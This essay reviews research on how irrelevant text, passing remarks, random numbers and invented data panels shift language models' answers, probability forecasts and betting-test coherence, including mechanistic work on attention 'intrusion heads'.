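An average can hide most of the effect of unrelated text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, and SimpleQA asks for short facts. The invented words were random strings of three to eight letters, so they contained no facts and as little meaning as possible. The eight models, which included GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3, all ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

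Average accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. To look behind the average, the researchers calculated the change for each question i:

Δ_i = accuracy with the invented words - accuracy without them.

The first measure, instability, is the average size of the change in accuracy, |Δ_i|, over all questions. The second, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. Suppose a test has ten questions, and the added text cuts accuracy on one from 90% to 40%, raises it on another from 40% to 90%, and doesn't change it on the rest. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

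| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | -2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | -3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The figures of 13.6 and 53.2 are the highest in the study. Grok's result on MMLU-Pro shows more clearly than the first figure how an average can hide an effect. Grok's average accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 21.4 points. The first figure is for Gemini on GPQA, where average accuracy also rose by 8.5 points.

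These figures already allow for chance. Each model answered every question 20 times without the invented words and 20 times with them, twice for each of ten different texts. Imagine a question that a model gets right half the time in both conditions. The difference between the two sets of 20 answers has a standard deviation of

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) = 0.158,

which makes the average absolute difference about 13 percentage points even though the text did nothing. The worst-tail measure is more exposed to this problem, since picking the largest drops also picks out the questions that had bad luck.

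Zhang and colleagues estimated the error from the answers given without the invented words. They drew one random set of these answers as the baseline and others to stand in for the answers with added text, then calculated both measures. Any difference between the sets was due to chance. The average over 1,000 such trials is the noise floor, which they subtracted from the observed figure. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the observed worst-tail drop was 65.3 points and the noise floor was 12.1, which leaves 53.2.

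The researchers acknowledge that this correction is approximate. In a separate check, they used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the drop. Mistral's drop was then 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8. The interval is wide because a tenth of the 190 GPQA questions is only 19. Nearly all the other drops were also a little larger in this check, so the correction probably subtracted slightly too much.

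A question that the invented words made one model answer worse was no more likely than any other to be affected in the same way in another model. Across pairs of models, the correlation between the changes on each MMLU-Pro question averaged 0.00. Noise can't explain this lack of correlation, because within a single model the changes in one half of the answers correlated with those in the other half at 0.73 on average.

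A model's uncertainty before the text was added helped predict the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 - s), where s is the share of correct answers without the added text, so it is highest for questions that the model gets right half the time. Its rank correlation with the squared change was a modest 0.21. The correlation was the same on the log-odds scale, so it doesn't arise just because a 50% success rate has more room to move than a 98% one. Uncertainty barely predicted whether the text would help or hurt. The ambiguity of the question, as judged by three other models, predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

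Even ten tokens of invented words changed answers. For GPT-5.4, though, these changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens, so a test with a short text would not have identified the questions whose answers a long text changed. More natural text, such as random web pages or earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark, also made answers unstable, partly on the same questions.

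Reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 also became much steadier with a little reasoning, but going from medium to high effort did not further reduce its worst-tail degradation. This is consistent with the findings of Rodionov and colleagues, who compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning on harder problems, since a model can benefit from reasoning and still reason less when the prompt contains irrelevant text.

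### What happens inside the model

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced this interference through the internal calculations of five small open models. In their running example, adding "Computers are useful." before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score for "Berlin" by 1.1. The scores are logarithmic, so if the other words' scores stayed the same, the odds of "Berlin" would fall to a third of what they were.

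A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. Components called MLPs work on one token at a time and add information associated with it, while attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next word from the numbers for the last token, which is "is" in this example.

The irrelevant sentence left the information stored at "Germany" intact. The MLPs added associations there about as strongly as before, but they also added associations to the words of the irrelevant sentence. Some attention heads then copied those words to the last position, even when the prompt gave no reason to repeat them. The heads that normally select an answer of the right kind, such as a city, mostly ignored the irrelevant sentence. Support for "Berlin" therefore fell even though the model still had the relevant knowledge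 and had not treated "Computers" as a capital.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this loss to a small group of attention heads that they call intrusion heads. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier tokens. Without the extra sentence, the intrusion heads attend to the question and to a marker at the start of the prompt. Adding the sentence shifts some of their attention to the unrelated words. The information they copy from those words raises the scores of "Computers" and related terms, but has almost no direct effect on the score of "Berlin". The score of "Berlin" falls mainly because the heads now copy less information from the question.

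The researchers tested this account by changing the calculation while the model was running:

- They replaced all the information at the last position, at one layer, with the information from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average across two sets of maths problems, a question-answering benchmark and a set of medical questions. It isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who can run the clean prompt already has the clean answer, but it suggests that most of the damage passes through that one position.
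- They stopped about ten intrusion heads, or 1% of all the heads, from reading the context. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy and mostly preserved the benefit of helpful passages. Someone still has to mark which part of the prompt is context.
- They blocked a larger group of 20 heads, including some that the model also uses to read helpful evidence. This recovered only 30.5%, so blocking more of the model's reading was worse than blocking the right part of it.

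These experiments show that the intrusion heads matter, but not that they are the only cause. The largest model had about 8 billion parameters, and none of the models had been trained to follow instructions, so larger chat models may behave differently.

The content of unrelated text can also shape the answer. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, put a fact about one thing before an unfinished sentence about another. Llama-3 completed a sentence about the original language of *A Secret* with "French", but it answered "Japanese" when the prompt first stated that Honda produces the Honda Civic. The model apparently combined the required type of answer, a language, with a country associated with Honda. Of 500 candidate answers that appeared only after the irrelevant sentence, 71% fitted this pattern. Across all the sentences, Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to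 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed, many of them from one wrong answer to another.

This risk differs from the one posed by invented words. A forecaster could average out random shifts, but not a consistent shift caused by the subject of an unrelated passage. These experiments don't show whether a paragraph about a bankruptcy raises a model's estimate of an unrelated risk.

### What carries over to forecasts of events

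None of these studies asked for the probability of a future event. A change in a model's confidence in its answer may come partly from a change in the answer, which can't happen when the event is fixed. The accuracy figures are even harder to apply to stated probabilities. If a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 runs, but in 8 of 20 after an irrelevant text, its accuracy has fallen by 50 points, but the same text wouldn't necessarily move a stated probability by 50 points.

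The warning about averages does apply to forecasts, because drift in opposite directions can cancel out there too. The internal account may also apply, since a model writes the digits of a probability the same way it writes "Berlin", and irrelevant text could weaken the influence of the facts on those digits. This hypothesis has not yet been tested on forecasts.

The closest evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about pictures. Whether a photograph contains a dog is a fixed fact, like the outcome of a named event, and the wording around the question can't change it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, compared the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after adding an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They used the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is the log-odds of "yes" when those are the only possible answers.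 The new log-odds followed the old ones closely along a straight line:

new log-odds ≈ a × old log-odds + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that accepts images, a was 0.55 and b was -1.05 on questions about whether an object was present. The value of a means that the passage shrank the log-odds towards zero (a probability of 50%), and the value of b means that it also pushed them towards "no". Wang and colleagues suggest that the log-odds shrink because the added text takes up some of the model's attention, which is similar to Kukreja and colleagues' account.

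With these values, a probability of 90% for "yes" becomes 54%, and 50% becomes 26%. A probability of 2% becomes 4%, because at that end of the scale the shrinkage outweighs the push towards "no". Any "yes" that started below about 87% turns into a "no". If forecasts behaved like this, an unrelated passage would raise a 2% risk and lower a 90% one, so adding or subtracting a constant couldn't correct both. But the numbers describe token probabilities in one small image model, so they can't be used to predict what a current model will state about a recession.

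The way the prompt introduced the passage also mattered. When Wang and colleagues presented it as a caption "possibly related to the image", Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on one benchmark, up from 4.3%, although other models reacted much less. Some of this shift may be reasonable. A caption that might describe the picture but doesn't mention a dog is weak evidence that there is no dog. Someone testing a forecasting model has the same difficulty, because a passage under the heading "relevant news" is harder to dismiss than the same passage with no heading.

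Some measures of confidence distinguish information from filler better than others. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied guessing games and replaced the latest hint with an uninformative exchange, in which someone asks whether this is a valid hint and is told "Yes". The measure that best distinguished real hints from filler was the probability the model gave to the token "yes" when asked whether the hints so far were enough to determine the answer.

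## Passing remarks and stray numbers in a forecasting request

Andrews and Sarkar provide the most direct evidence on forecasts of real events. They added the note about coffee and six other short remarks to requests for a stock forecast. They then measured how badly a model's answers to related questions contradicted each other, expressed as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. They did not measure drift in single answers.

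### A betting test of coherence

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If a bettor can trade at these probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if a party wins costs 60 cents. The bettor can sell one ticket on each party for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1, keeping at least 20 cents whoever wins.

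A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, such bets exist against anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent probabilities, meaning ones that follow those rules. A guaranteed profit of zero therefore means that the answers are coherent.

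Andrews and Sarkar applied the test in four steps:

1. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at -1, 0 and 1 standard deviations.
2. They listed all 14 events that combine these ranges, such as "below -1" or "between -1 and 1", leaving out the impossible event and the certain one.
3. They asked the model for the probability of each event in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers.
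4. They used a computer to find the bets with the highest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

In symbols, the profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij - p_i) ], with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the stated probability of event i, and b_i is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. M_ij is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the bettor's total gain or loss for a given range. The minimum is the bettor's result in the worst range, and the maximum is the best worst-case result that any allowed set of bets can achieve. Without the limit on the total stake, the bettor could double any profit by doubling every bet.

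In one unusually incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between -1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between -1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bettor stakes a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third of a unit against the wide one. The tickets cost 0.2611 and the bettor receives 0.2722. If the return falls between -1 and 1, one of the narrow tickets pays exactly what the bettor owes on the wide one. If it falls outside, nobody owes anything. Either way the bettor keeps

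(0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833) / 3 = 0.0111.

Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, measured by the answer that has to move most. In the example, the bettor's profit disappears if the model raises the two lower answers by 0.0111 each and lowers the third by the same amount. True probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points. The test gives only this minimum, and the actual errors could be much larger.

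The same bets can exploit drift. If a model gives 10% without a remark and 20% with it, a bettor can buy at 10% and sell at 20%. With half a unit on each side, the profit is 0.05, which is half the gap and also the minimum error that the two answers imply. But Andrews and Sarkar placed bets only among answers to prompts with the same remark, so a remark that moved all 14 answers coherently would not affect their measure.

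### Incoherence without any remark

The sample consisted of 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models and collected 365,100 answers. Most of their experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had released just before this period, so its training data is unlikely to include the returns.

With no remark in the prompt, the average guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021 per unit staked (95% interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain profits of this size, because the model gave four decimal places and rounding at that level produces a profit of at most 0.00005.

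GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least. The profit against Mistral was 0.1994, compared with 0.25 against a model that answered 50% to all 14 questions, so Mistral's answers were not much more coherent than that model's.

The more coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profits differed by a factor of almost 100. The test therefore distinguishes models well, but a large difference in coherence may correspond to a small difference in accuracy.

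The test also works for events that nobody can check yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the profit for the next day's return.

### The seven remarks

Each remark appeared between the list of returns and the question, introduced as an additional note from the person requesting the forecast. Incoherence increased most after the expression of optimism and after a remark that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Smaller but statistically significant increases followed the notes about coffee and the phone battery, a remark that the requester was scared of what the stock might do, and a remark that about 10% of the requester's savings were in the company. The seventh remark, about a love of gambling, is the only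 one that Andrews and Sarkar don't list as significant.

They report that irrelevant details can raise incoherence by an order of magnitude, which would take the profit from a baseline of 0.0021 to roughly 0.02. At least one of the 14 answers must then have shifted by about 1.8 percentage points, because a set of answers can't move further from coherence than the answers themselves have moved.

The drift need not have been much larger than that. Suppose a model's coherent answers for the four ranges are 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%, and a remark pulls each one-twentieth of the way towards 70%. They become 17.75%, 36.75%, 36.75% and 17.75%, which add up to 109%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a unit on each range makes a profit of 0.09/4 = 0.0225. Shifts of two or three points per answer could account for the strongest effects in the study, but the shifts could also have been much larger if rises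 in some answers mostly offset falls in others.

The profit also doesn't show which way the answers moved. A pull towards 50% would make the four ranges add up to more than 100% too, so the increase after the battery remark doesn't prove that 70% acted as an anchor. The coffee remark contains no number but still had a significant effect. Comparing a battery at 70% with a battery at 20% would isolate the number's influence, but Andrews and Sarkar used only one battery level.

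These results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and one kind of forecast. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models at the start, and the others could be more or less sensitive to the remarks.

### Other text, and asking everything at once

Informative text can also raise incoherence. Naming the company raised it by a small but significant amount, and adding a news headline about the company raised it by a large amount. Incoherence after a remark therefore doesn't show that the model mistook the remark for evidence. Extra text may raise incoherence because it gives the model more to weigh, and the model weighs things differently in each session.

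Incoherence fell significantly when the prompt included the number of past returns in each range. It rose by a large amount when the model had to count them itself, use the shares as starting estimates and then apply its judgement. Forecasts for the next day were also more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt reduced incoherence the most, cutting the profit almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events without such a simple relationship made incoherence worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the model reconcile related answers, not merely from asking several questions at once.

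Joint questioning may not reduce drift, however. Andrews and Sarkar changed one feature of the prompt at a time, so they did not test joint questioning in combination with the remarks. A model given all 14 questions at once could produce answers that are fully consistent with one another but every one of them too optimistic.

Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Jhang tested four models on problems with three mutually exclusive options and known correct probabilities, using the format with several weighted estimates. When a single prompt asked for all three probabilities and required them to add up to 100%, the average error was 8.67 percentage points. When Jhang asked about each option in a separate call and then rescaled the answers to add up to 100%, the error was 6.96 points, which was 1.71 points lower (95% interval 0.75 to 2.76). A joint prompt without the requirement, followed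 by rescaling, gave an error of 7.40 points, which was not clearly different from the error with separate calls. Someone who needs coherent probabilities for a few exclusive outcomes can therefore get them by dividing each estimate by their total, though this doesn't work as easily for overlapping events.

Averaging repeated answers helped GPT-OSS-120B only slightly. In theory, it can't increase the average profit, because contradictions that point in different directions partly cancel out. But this model's answers hardly vary from run to run, so there was little to cancel. Most of the incoherence was systematic, and averaging reduces only random error.

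### Slot machines and random numbers

Researchers have studied stray numbers more closely in questions about facts. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 40 questions, such as how much a pelican weighs, and put an irrelevant number before each, such as the number a slot machine had stopped on. They asked every question 100 times with the number and 100 times without it. They counted a question as affected if the answers differed by more than 20% on average and the difference was statistically significant.

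In another 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, and then estimate the answer. Huang and colleagues compared the estimates that followed a high number with those that followed a low one. They counted a question as affected if the estimates differed significantly and the gap between them was more than 40% of the gap between the two numbers.

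| Model | Affected by an irrelevant number | Affected after a higher-or-lower question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 5.0% | 33.3% |

The smallest models were the most easily moved by an irrelevant number, and Qwen3-235B was almost unaffected. Reasoning may have helped, but the table is weak evidence of that. GPT-4o, which does not write out its reasoning before answering, did about as well as DeepSeek-R1; they differed by about one question out of 40. The reasoning models were also affected much more once they had compared the answer with the number. The measure for irrelevant numbers counts shifts in either direction, so some of the affected answers may have moved away from the number.

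When Huang and colleagues told two smaller models to think carefully about the question, the share of questions affected by an irrelevant number rose slightly, from 29.0% to 34.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.0% to 37.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving Llama helpful background knowledge raised its share to 62.2%. Further training on conversations without the bias reduced it a little in both models.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, studied answers on a scale from 0% to 100%, which is closer to a probability forecast. The prompts included a number from a spinner or similar device, a question about whether a percentage was higher or lower than that number, and then a request for an estimate. One question was about the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that the model gave to each whole percentage and took the average,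 rather than collecting written answers.

Changing the spinner's number from 10 to 65 raised the average answer by 7.17 percentage points in the median model. People in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment gave median estimates of 25% after the number 10 and 45% after 65, a difference of 20 points. The comparison is rough because the people answered one question and the models answered five different ones. All six models were small and old, with the newest from the generation of Llama 2 and Gemma 2B. Individual models sometimes shifted by much more than the median.

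Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the source of such shifts inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Largely the same internal connections carried the influence of low and high numbers. But knowing which connections mattered most in a base model was less helpful for identifying those that mattered most in its instruction-tuned version. A correction designed for one version may therefore fail in the other.

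Jhang's experiment on anchoring included newer models and varied where the number supposedly came from. The 50 questions asked for factual quantities, and the prompt mentioned a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". Jhang measured the effect as

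[ln(estimate after high number) - ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) - ln(low number)].

The index is 0 if the number has no effect on the model's estimate and 1 if the estimate changes in full proportion to the number. If the true value were 90, the two numbers would be 135 and 60, so the higher would be 2.25 times the lower.

With random numbers, Qwen3-8B without reasoning had an index of about 0.946, which means that its estimate after the high number would typically be more than twice its estimate after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b the index was 0.039, a difference of about 3%, and gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. A number that the prompt described as random thus had little effect on the estimates of the recent, larger models. Changing the answer format could increase the effect. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates, the index of gpt-oss-120b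 rose to 0.197, although that of Qwen3-8B fell to 0.338.

The low index for gpt-oss-120b is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Sarkar's results, because they found that a battery level of 70% significantly raised the same model's incoherence. One difference is that a model may have learned a factual quantity in training, whereas nobody knows tomorrow's share price. Jhang points out that if a model has learned the answer, it is reasonable for a number in the prompt not to affect its response. The betting test is also sensitive to drift of only a few percentage points. The battery remark may also have affected the model mainly as a distraction, like the coffee remark, rather than through its number.

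There is little evidence on how random numbers affect language models' answers to probability questions with known answers. Jhang ran a pilot in which GPT-4o mini combined the rates of two groups. Its answers were about 3.3 percentage points higher after a high irrelevant number than after a low one, but the pilot had only four problems per condition.

### Worthless information in human judgment

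Psychologists studied the effect of worthless information on people long before language models existed. In a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), people read a personality sketch of someone from a group of engineers and lawyers and estimated the probability that the person was an engineer. Some people learned that engineers made up 70% of the group, and others learned that the share was 30%. If the sketch fits both professions equally well, the answers should be 70% and 30%.

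*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) combines the original study with later replications. After reading an uncharacteristic sketch, people answered 63% and 43% on average. Both answers are closer to 50% than the base rates are, so people underweighted the base rates even though the sketch gave them no reason to.

Li and Rui then gave six models a version with computer scientists and humanities professors, and base rates of 75% and 25%. When the description didn't suggest either profession, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B answered 75% and 25%. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 71% and 27%, and Mistral Large answered 75% and 50%. Most of the models did better than people, but the problem is famous and they may have learned its solution in training.

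The models did much worse when the description matched a stereotype. For a man who sounded like a computer scientist, GPT-4o answered 78% with the high base rate and 74% with the low one. The correct answers depend on how strong the evidence in the description is, but the change in base rate multiplies the prior odds by nine, so it should multiply the final odds by nine as well. GPT-4o's odds changed by a factor of only 1.25. The models could set aside an uninformative description, but a stereotypical one almost replaced the base rate. An expression of optimism or fear about a stock is more like a stereotypical description than a remark about coffee is.

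*The Dilution Effect*, a 1981 paper by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, similarly reported that useful evidence can influence people's judgment less when it comes with worthless details. For example, a forecaster who rightly gave a probability of 10% based on a stock's past returns might move towards 50% after hearing what someone ate for breakfast.

Later evidence on the effect is mixed. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) cites an experiment by LaBella and Koehler (2004) in which people revised their estimates after each new piece of evidence and largely ignored the neutral pieces. But in the 2026 paper's own experiments, neutral clues often made people go back to exactly 50%, as if the earlier evidence no longer counted. This happened substantially more often when the clue was part of a story, even though its statistical content was the same. Some people may have used 50% to mean "I don't know" rather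 than to state a probability, as in the surveys about unlikely events.

Dilution could explain why a remark without a number raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since a pull towards 50% has that effect. Testing this would require checking whether the remark raised the model's answers for unlikely events and lowered those for likely ones, as dilution should.

More capable models make fewer of the classic human mistakes, at least on textbook questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models ten questions from the psychology literature about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. But unlike a request for a stock forecast, these questions have known solutions that a model can recognise.

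### The assumption that a remark is relevant

People and models may both be right to take passing remarks seriously. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a cooperative speaker says what is relevant. If someone describes a person's character and then asks about that person's job, the listener may fairly conclude that the description was meant to help. Similarly, a model might treat a note in a forecasting request as evidence because the requester chose to include it.

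Andrews and Sarkar's prompts somewhat support this reading, because they present each remark as an additional note from the requester. But the remarks about coffee, the battery and the savings all end with "by the way", which normally marks a change of subject.

The defence also has to explain the incoherence, not only a change in the forecast. Suppose the requester's fear is a sign that the stock is volatile. The model should then raise the probability of large gains and losses, and lower the probability of small ones by the same total amount. Its answers would change but remain coherent. Andrews and Sarkar make this point about most of the remarks.

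The gut feeling of 70% is an exception. Because each question came in a separate session with the same note, the requester in effect gave 70% to a large loss in one session and 70% to the absence of a large loss in another. A forecaster who gave the requester's guess a weight of 5% would move from 15% to 17.75% for the large loss and from 85% to 84.25% for its absence. These add up to 102%, although each answer is a reasonable response to its own prompt. The contradiction comes from the requester's guesses, and a model without access to the other sessions can't detect it.

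| Remark | Effect on incoherence | Could it be evidence about the return? | Could that explain incoherent answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling of 70% | One of the two largest | Weakly | Yes |
| Optimism | One of the two largest | Possibly | Only if it refers to the event in the question |
| Fear about the stock | Significant | Possibly | No |
| 10% of savings invested | Significant | Hardly | No |
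| Phone battery at 70% | Significant | No | No |
| Coffee | Significant | No | No |
| Love of gambling | Not listed as significant | No | No |

The defence is therefore strongest for the gut feeling and has some force for the optimism, the two remarks with the largest effects. The requester was optimistic about "this", which could mean the stock or whichever event the question named. The order-of-magnitude increase is thus weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears. The smaller increases after the coffee and battery remarks are better evidence, because those remarks are irrelevant whatever the requester intended.

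Experiments suggest that a number's apparent relevance explains only part of its influence. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested six models that rate images, using 700 images with an embedded number from 0 to 10. The number explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the model. The researchers also tested three of the models with four wordings that gave the number different purposes. The models reacted differently to the four wordings, as expected if relevance matters, but the number had a significant effect with all four.

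Qwen3-8B's response to Jhang's random-number condition is harder to defend, because the prompt said outright that the number came from an unrelated generator. The model's answers still moved almost in full proportion to the number. Asking whether the answer was higher or lower than the number could have made it look like a sensible point of comparison, which might justify a small shift, but hardly one this large.

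The defence also assumes that a person decided to mention the remark. Many prompts contain text that nobody chose for the question, such as a user's saved notes or a template that a program fills in. A remark in such a prompt is no sign that anyone thought it relevant, and a model often can't tell which kind of prompt it has received.

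## Data displays that look relevant but carry no information

A panel of market indicators is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to a share price than a remark about coffee, because professional forecasters use such panels. A 2026 experiment tested whether market panels make language models more willing to forecast price movements that are nearly as unpredictable as coin flips.

### Answer, search or decline

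The main questions were whether a share price would be higher after ten trading days. The 40 cases were balanced between rises and falls, and all came after the models' training data ended. Past prices are of very little use for predicting such short-term movements, so a forecaster with no better information should give a probability close to 50%.

The researcher asked 12 models the questions with three levels of evidence: no data, two prices, and a full panel of prices and technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices and trading volumes). The models could answer, call a tool to look for more information, or decline. If a model answered, it also had to give the probability of a rise, from 0 to 100.

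The models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw the bare question, 14.8% with two prices and 54.0% with the full panel. But when the panel visibly belonged to a different company, they answered only 3.5% of the time. The models could therefore dismiss an obviously irrelevant display. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that passages from a different field affected their models less than passages on a neighbouring topic.

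The models also answered more often when the panel had more indicators. In a test with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency events, the models never answered when the panel had no indicators. They answered 5.4% of the time with two indicators, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

The models could read the panels accurately. When a panel did contain the answer to a question about cryptocurrencies, sports or weather, they almost always answered, and only one of their 859 answers was wrong.

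The experiment treats declining as the correct response to an unpredictable question. This is debatable, since a model that predicts the result of a coin flip and states a probability of 50% has given a good forecast. The harm from answering depends on the probability the model states and on how someone uses the answer.

### Panels of invented numbers

Another experiment varied how much of the display was true. It covered 24 events, each defined by an asset and a date, and again used 12 models.

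| Display | What it showed | Share of decisions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | Real prices, recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full, real | The same, plus more indicators and a label for the state of the market | 37.6% |
| Full, partly invented | Real prices and market label, false technical indicators | 38.3% |
| Full, wholly invented | Nothing true except the asset's symbol | 36.8% |

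The researcher sometimes calls the reduced display "no panel", but it contained real market data, so 24.5% is not the rate for a question asked without any data. The false figures were values from another date, adjusted to be consistent with each other.

The wholly invented panel raised the share of answers by 12.3 percentage points over the reduced display (90% interval 9.6 to 15.1). Its effect was 0.8 points below the real panel's (interval 4.5 below to 2.7 above). The researcher counted a difference of less than five points as equivalence, but chose that margin after seeing an estimate. In a separate run with 48 new events and seven models, partly invented panels produced 2.6 points more answers than real ones, and the upper end of the interval was 5.9 points.

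The models responded similarly to real and invented panels, which is not very surprising because they had no way to detect that the invented numbers were false. A person given an invented panel would probably have treated it as genuine too. If the models made a mistake, it was to treat even a real panel as grounds for a forecast. The practical problem for users is that a broken data feed could produce as many confident-looking forecasts as a working one.

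### Which models responded

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Three models from one developer, Anthropic, produced most of the effect:

| Model | Reduced display | Full, real | Full, partly invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

Together, these models answered 1.4% of the time with the reduced display and 40.3% with the real panel. This rise accounts for about three quarters of the average increase across all 12 models. The models also answered 40.3% of the time when the panel was completely invented.

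DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus and two versions of Grok never answered in the comparison of reduced, real and partly invented displays. Qwen's result is weak evidence of restraint, because 75% of its responses were unreadable and the researcher counted them as not answering. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma answered 88% to 100% of the time with every display. The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, reacted only slightly to the differences between displays.

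These differences did not carry over to other questions. With full panels about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered an unpredictable question, Gemma answered only 23.6% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1%. A model may therefore resist one kind of display but respond to another.

The weather questions are the weakest part of this evidence, although they showed the largest increase of the three subjects. The share of answers rose from 9.1% without a panel to 55.7% with a full one. But the weather panel included a real forecast of the chance of rain, which has some predictive value even ten days ahead, so answering may have been reasonable. The researcher also had no recorded outcomes for these questions. The increase on the cryptocurrency questions, from 9.4% to 34.7%, is better evidence that models answer when they have no basis to.

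### How far the stated probability moved

In the main stock experiment, the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 points with the full panel, while the share of cases in which the models chose to answer rose by 48 points. If the panels had led the models to answer mainly by causing drift, the stated probabilities should have moved far from 50%. The researcher concludes that the models' beliefs hardly changed and that the problem is their decision to act on them.

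The conclusion fits the figures, but distance from 50% does not measure drift. A model that moves from 46% to 54% has drifted eight points but is still four points from 50%. The prompt also asked for a probability only when the model chose to answer. If the averages cover only those answers, the first comes from about 31 forecasts and the second from 257, with different mixtures of models and questions. Measuring drift would require a probability from every model at every level of evidence, even when it would otherwise decline.

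In the cryptocurrency test, the models also estimated their own predictive edge. The average estimate rose from 2.0 with no indicators to 14.1 with seven, although not every response included this figure. The panel may therefore have affected the models' estimates of their forecasting ability more than their estimates about the price.

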